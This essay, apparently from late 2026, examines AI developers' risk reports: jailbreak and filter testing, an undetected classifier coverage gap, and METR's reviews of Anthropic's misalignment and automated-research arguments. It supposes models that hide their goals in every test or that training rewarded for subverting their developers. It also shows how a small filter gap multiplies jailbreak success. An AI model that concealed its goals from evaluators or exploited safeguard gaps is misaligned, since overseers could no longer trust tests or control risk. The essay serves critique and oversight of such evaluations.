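Even a claim with precise numbers can be hard to interpret. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* tests whether attackers could recover a model's hidden reasoning, which they could use to train a rival model without the same safeguards. Automated attacks succeeded 54.0% of the time against GPT-6 Astra with its original safeguards and 0.2% against GPT-6.2 Astra with updated ones.

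The protected system clearly did better on this test, but both the model and the safeguards changed. Testing GPT-6.2 Astra with the old safeguards would separate their effects. The test measures how often attackers recover the reasoning, but an estimate of harm would also need to include what they could do with it.

In its February rating for known chemical and biological weapons, Anthropic goes further and draws a conclusion about risk. Tests showed that Opus 4.6 had high levels of knowledge in biology and chemistry, so Anthropic relied on its protections to keep the risk "very low but not negligible".

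Anthropic compared the risk from Opus 4.6 with the risk from other developers' systems and, separately, with the risk in a hypothetical industry where every developer behaved as Anthropic did. Neither baseline was Opus 4.6 without its protections, so the rating describes the remaining risk but doesn't show how much the protections reduced it.

The rating also covers several configurations. Most people used Opus 4.6 with filters, but some vetted customers were exempt. Claude Sonnet 4, an older and weaker model that was still widely used, had lighter protections, such as refusal training and a channel for reporting vulnerabilities. An attacker can choose among these configurations, so a strong result for Opus 4.6 with filters isn't enough to support the rating.

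Anthropic measured how well the filters worked by having testers try to break them, including outsiders it paid for reporting weaknesses. It also searched for widely available universal jailbreaks. This search suits the threat, since people with few resources are more likely to copy a jailbreak than to invent one. But a search of public sources is unlikely to find a jailbreak that its inventor has kept secret. The only sign of uncertainty about the rating in the report's summary is the phrase "not negligible", which could describe a one-in-a-thousand or a one-in-a-million chance.

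A shortage of usable jailbreaks makes a catastrophe less likely, but the conclusion that the risk is "very low" also depends on how many people would try to build a weapon and how far they would get, which are the inputs to the uplift model. It also depends on the filters running everywhere Anthropic thinks they are.

In August, Anthropic disclosed that it had failed to notice a gap in its classifiers for eleven months, according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). The company retroactively raised its rating for this threat, though to no higher than "low". Anthropic first used these protections in May 2025, so the eleven months must have included the date it published the February report.

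A small gap in a filter's coverage can greatly increase attackers' success rate. Suppose attackers succeed in 0.1% of attempts when the filter is on and 20% when it is off, and a fault causes the filter to miss 1% of traffic. The overall success rate is then about 0.3%, three times the tested rate, and two-thirds of the successes come from the unfiltered 1%. An attacker who discovers the fault would succeed 20% of the time. A company also needs to check how much of its real traffic passes through the filter, because more jailbreak tests of the working filter wouldn't reveal the fault.

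### METR's reviews of Anthropic

METR reviewed parts of Anthropic's risk reports four times in 2026, with different levels of access.

| Review | Material METR used | Main finding |
|---|---|---|
| March: sabotage by Opus 4.6 | Unredacted report and other materials | The report presented its evidence clearly in general, but needed more analysis in places |
| May: automated research, February report | Report and non-public materials | The report didn't adequately support its conclusion |
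| October: misalignment, August report | Anthropic's internal report only | The risk was low, but the methodology was questionable |
| November: automated research, August report | Private version of the report and extensive internal data | The risk was low, but the models may have crossed an early warning threshold |

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) summarised Anthropic's argument and described what the company had redacted from the public version. Readers can't see the missing passages, but they at least know that someone outside the company has checked them. Anthropic then revised the report, and METR reviewed the new version too.

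The May review was much more critical. Anthropic had argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6 or a weaker model automating research in any field. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found the argument inadequate and criticised its survey evidence. Surveys can show what people believe a model can do, but watching the model attempt the work is usually better evidence. METR updated its review to cover changes Anthropic planned to make to the public report, but still found that the report didn't adequately support its conclusion.

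Anthropic's August report made a more detailed argument about misalignment, using claims with different levels of confidence. Anthropic claimed that its models were "very unlikely" to have severe misalignment that appeared in most situations but had gone unnoticed. It supported this with four individually weaker claims. Anthropic judged such misalignment "unlikely" based on experience with earlier models and, separately, on the results of the alignment tests, but only "somewhat unlikely" based on each of two claims about training.

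Several weak pieces of evidence can add up to a strong conclusion if they are independent. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 20% chance that a model has this kind of misalignment, then sees three pieces of evidence that are each three times as likely if the model doesn't have it. If the pieces are independent, the estimate falls to about 0.9%. If a single problem, such as a model that hides its goals in every test, could explain all three, they may count as only one piece of evidence, in which case the estimate falls only to about 8%.

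This claim matters because Anthropic was less confident about what would happen if it were wrong. It thought its mitigations were only "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe from misalignment that was both pervasive and unknown. The report also includes Claude's review of the assessment, but Claude is Anthropic's own model and so is not an independent reviewer.

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed this argument for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They describe their review as relatively lightweight, and they had less access than Anthropic has since promised independent evaluators. According to thezvi, METR questioned the methodology but affirmed that the risk was low.

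Anthropic could have stopped METR from publishing the October review or redacted any part of it. It did neither, and METR says its conclusions didn't change in response to Anthropic's comments, which is reassuring about this review. But if a company can veto reviews, the public may never see the harshest ones, so a series of favourable reviews is weaker evidence than it would be without the veto.

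For the November review, METR had much better access. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models covered by the August report was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research. These findings are compatible because an early warning threshold is meant to be crossed before the danger arises.

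METR also estimated that the capabilities of Anthropic's models were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, as quoted in thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI doing AI research, and saw no bottleneck that would prevent it from continuing. The faster period includes February, when Anthropic called the risk from automated research very low. An argument that relies on a model's limited abilities may not stay valid for long when abilities are improving this quickly. The acceleration doesn't show that the February rating was wrong, though, since faster research isn't itself a catastrophe.

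Risk Reports can also be out of date when they appear. The August report described the situation as of 15 July, and METR published its review of the section on automated research almost four months after that date. By then, Anthropic had released newer models.

### Weak arguments and high risks

METR found Anthropic's February argument inadequate. An inadequate safety argument deserves criticism, but it doesn't show that the risk was high.

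When a company's safety argument fails, the best response is to return to the risk estimate a reader would have had without it. That estimate is low for a small chatbot that can't do much, so a bad safety report hardly matters. It could be quite high for a model that can find and exploit unknown software flaws without help, and the company then needs a strong argument to lower it. A failed argument is also mild evidence of a problem, since a company with better evidence would probably have used it.

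In 2025, Zach Stein-Perlman, who runs AI Lab Watch, argued more broadly that evaluation reports from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic mostly didn't support the companies' claims. He said companies often reported that a model did well on tests of dangerous capabilities, then concluded that it was safe without explaining why. For example, a company might report that its model beat experts on a biology test but still couldn't meaningfully help a novice. That could be true if the test left out the hardest parts of making a weapon, but the company needs to say so, and preferably also say what result would have changed its conclusion.

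This criticism was mainly about claims that models lacked dangerous capabilities. Companies now admit more often that their most capable models could be dangerous. This removes one weak argument but makes the evidence for their mitigations more important. Claims about mitigations can have the same gap, for instance when a company reports a low attack success rate and concludes that the risk is low.

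Company frameworks have also scored badly. *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (December 2025) assessed twelve of them against 65 criteria based on risk management in safety-critical industries. Scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 52%. Most frameworks didn't set numerical limits on risk or specify when the company would pause development.

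These scores measure what companies have written down. A company might be more careful than its framework requires, or might publish an excellent framework and ignore it, so the scores are a poor guide to which company's models are most dangerous. They are better evidence that outsiders can't hold companies to a clear standard, because outsiders can't show that a company broke its own rules without knowing what those rules allow.

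### What companies withhold

Companies have some good reasons to keep evidence private. A detailed description of a successful jailbreak would help attackers, and an exact account of what a filter misses might too. OpenAI also cites intellectual property, but secrecy on those grounds more clearly benefits the company than the public.

Anthropic redacted much of METR's November research, including some of the findings that most influenced METR's conclusions about risk. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions make the work harder to check. In a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he said Anthropic withheld the information because it was commercially sensitive and because publishing exactly what was speeding up the company's research could help others go faster. He added that many of METR's conclusions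 matched his own and that Anthropic would publish its own analysis.

The second reason is plausible for research methods, which a rival could copy, but less convincing for most evidence about mitigations. A company can report how many people attacked its safeguards, for how long, with what access and how often they succeeded, without revealing how any attack worked. It can also publish the comparison with the unprotected model. These figures would give attackers little practical help, and they are much of what readers need to judge the claim.

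When a company can't publish the evidence, an outside reviewer can examine it. For the November review, METR had the right to disclose whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether METR's findings depended significantly on the redacted information. Such disclosures can show readers when they are relying on METR's judgement of evidence they can't check themselves.

OpenAI made similar arrangements in November with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, as ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports. METR will study alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and Transluce will look for gaps in the company's own alignment tests. Apollo will examine whether the training rewarded models for subverting their developers' intentions, whether tests or internal use revealed any attempts to do so, and whether the reasoning behind an attempt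 would be detectable.

thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes Apollo's terms. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential evidence, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo can explain how redactions affect its conclusions. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the findings.

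thezvi welcomed the choice of evaluators but argued that the agreements fall short of a pledge by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, to give outside evaluators the same access as employees. The restriction on interviews could matter a good deal, because staff may know about failures that no test recorded. The right to disclose a refusal reduces the problem, though readers would still have to guess what the employee said.
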